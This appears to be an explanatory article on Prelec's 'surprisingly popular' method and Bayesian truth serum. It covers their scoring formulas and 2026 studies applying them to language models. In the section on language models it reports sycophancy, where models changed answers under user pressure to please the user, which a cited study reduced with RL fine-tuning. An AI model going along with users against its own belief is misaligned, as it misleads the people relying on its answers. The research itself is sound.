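Asking people both what they think and how they expect others to answer can sometimes reveal more than asking only what they think. Prelec and colleagues propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more people give than the group predicted. The MIT students expected 23% to say that Philadelphia is not the capital, but 33% did, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

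To show why the second question is necessary, Prelec and colleagues constructed artificial versions of the Philadelphia question and a question about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. In both, everyone knows how people would vote if the city were or were not the capital, and reasons perfectly from their own answer.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
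| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidences are identical for the two questions, but the correct answers differ, so no formula that uses only votes and confidences can get both right. The predictions do distinguish the questions, because "yes" got fewer votes than anyone predicted for Philadelphia and more than anyone predicted for Columbia. A vote distribution is therefore limited as evidence of truth, and even a model that reproduced every vote and confidence perfectly couldn't tell the two cases apart from that information alone.

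The method also worked with real people, making 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted a fairly even split, which left few chances to overturn the majority.

Prelec and colleagues suggest that the method could also be used when nobody can verify the answer, as in disputes about artistic merit or history. It is guaranteed to find the answer best supported by the respondents' evidence, which is valuable if the question has an answer that people can have evidence for. On a moral question, a view may be surprisingly popular merely because its supporters keep quiet. If people expect 25% support and the true figure is 40%, we learn that they misjudged public opinion, not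 that the view is correct.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Nothing in this procedure stops people from lying about what they think. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which he proposed in 2004, gives each person a score that should make honesty the best strategy even when nobody knows the right answer. If $x_k$ is the share of people who give answer $k$, $\bar{y}_k$ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and $y_j$ the person's own prediction for each answer $j$, a person who answers $k$ gets

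$$\underbrace{\log_2\frac{x_k}{\bar{y}_k}}_{\text{information score}} + \underbrace{\sum_j x_j \log_2\frac{y_j}{x_j}}_{\text{prediction score}}$$

A surprisingly popular answer has a positive information score. If we treat the MIT students' average predictions as geometric means, "no" scores $\log_2(0.33/0.23) \approx 0.52$ and "yes" scores $\log_2(0.67/0.77) \approx -0.20$. The prediction score is the negative of the KL divergence between the actual and predicted shares, so a perfect prediction gets the maximum score of zero.

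People who wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital will get a low score, but they don't know that when they answer. In the artificial Philadelphia question, we can calculate the information score that each person should expect, given their beliefs and assuming everyone else is honest:

| What the person believes | Expected score for saying yes | Expected score for saying no |
|---|---|---|
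| Philadelphia is probably the capital | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| Philadelphia is probably not the capital | −0.20 | 0.47 |

People who believe the answer is yes and people who believe it is no both expect to do better by being honest. Someone who believes it is yes thinks others probably underestimate how many people will say yes, since some of those others believe it is no.

This result holds only if everyone starts from the same background beliefs and treats their own opinion as evidence about other people's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that the method also needs a large group, because it compares predictions with observed shares, and that it works only for questions with a fixed set of answers. Honesty is the best strategy if others are honest, but a group could coordinate on something else. With the two parts weighted equally, as above, the scores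 always add up to zero, so a group whose members all say yes and predict that everyone will say yes does as well on average as an honest group.

On a moral question, the truth serum can encourage people to report their sincere views and predict other people's carefully. The votes would then be a better record of opinion, although people can be sincere and still be wrong.

### The truth serum applied to language models

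Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the score to train a language model without answer keys. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to adopt whatever view the user expresses. For each true-or-false question, they sampled a group of responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how the group would answer, and used each response's score as its reward. Under pressure from the user, the trained model changed 4% of its answers, down from 23% before training, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%.

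The method works as the theory describes only if each response behaves like a separate person with private information. Mytsyk and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that a model writing one response has no access to how often it would give each answer. They also state that the method draws out the model's own belief rather than the correct answer. The gain in accuracy is consistent with this if the model could already answer most of the questions correctly but had changed its answers to please the user.

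In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the surprisingly popular rule can find correct answers that models don't reliably give. They used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and four sets of yes-or-no questions on common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and future events. Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two temperatures. The surprisingly popular rule, majority voting and three rules based on confidence or predicted popularity all failed to consistently beat a single answer. On questions about events after the models' training, no method did better than chance.

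On the expert questions, choosing the surprisingly *unpopular* answer was right 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take this as evidence that surprising popularity can be a sign that an answer is wrong. But the models' accuracy on these questions was only 5.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so reversing almost any of their answers would have produced a high score. The more general problem is that the models made the same mistakes. Even when the researchers gave them random strings of characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D, some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would explain. The surprisingly popular rule depends on a minority of respondents who know the answer and expect to be outvoted, and groups of models with similar training seldom include one.

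The models were better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying what was true. Forecasting how people will vote differs from being right in the same way. This distinction also affects related methods such as the one in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which scores a model by how much its answer helps another model predict the remaining models' answers. Knowing the truth can help with that prediction, but so can knowing a misconception the others share.

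### What each test leaves open

| Test | What it requires | What a good result supports | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching human votes | Many votes from a stated population | The model can predict how these people divide | Whether the most popular answer is right, and how sure each person is |
| Coherence | Several related or reworded questions | The model's estimates don't contradict each other | Whether any estimate is accurate |
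| Bayesian truth serum | Answers and predictions from a large group | Answers are surprisingly common and predictions fit the group | Whether the group is mistaken or has coordinated its answers |

The truth serum still partly depends on a reference, because it scores predictions against the group's own answers. When the group consists of responses from one model, a good prediction score shows that the model can describe its own behaviour. When told to answer A 70% of the time, GPT-4o always answered A. It would fail such a test if it predicted a 70–30 split and pass if it predicted 100% A, although its answers would be equally far from the requested split in both cases.

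For a contested question, comparing a model's confidence with human votes is the only one of these tests that measures whether the model can predict how opinion is divided. Coherence tests are easy enough to run alongside it and can expose errors even for groups that no survey has covered. For a factual question, none of the three tests can replace an answer key, and a model that matches the votes too closely may be repeating a common mistake.
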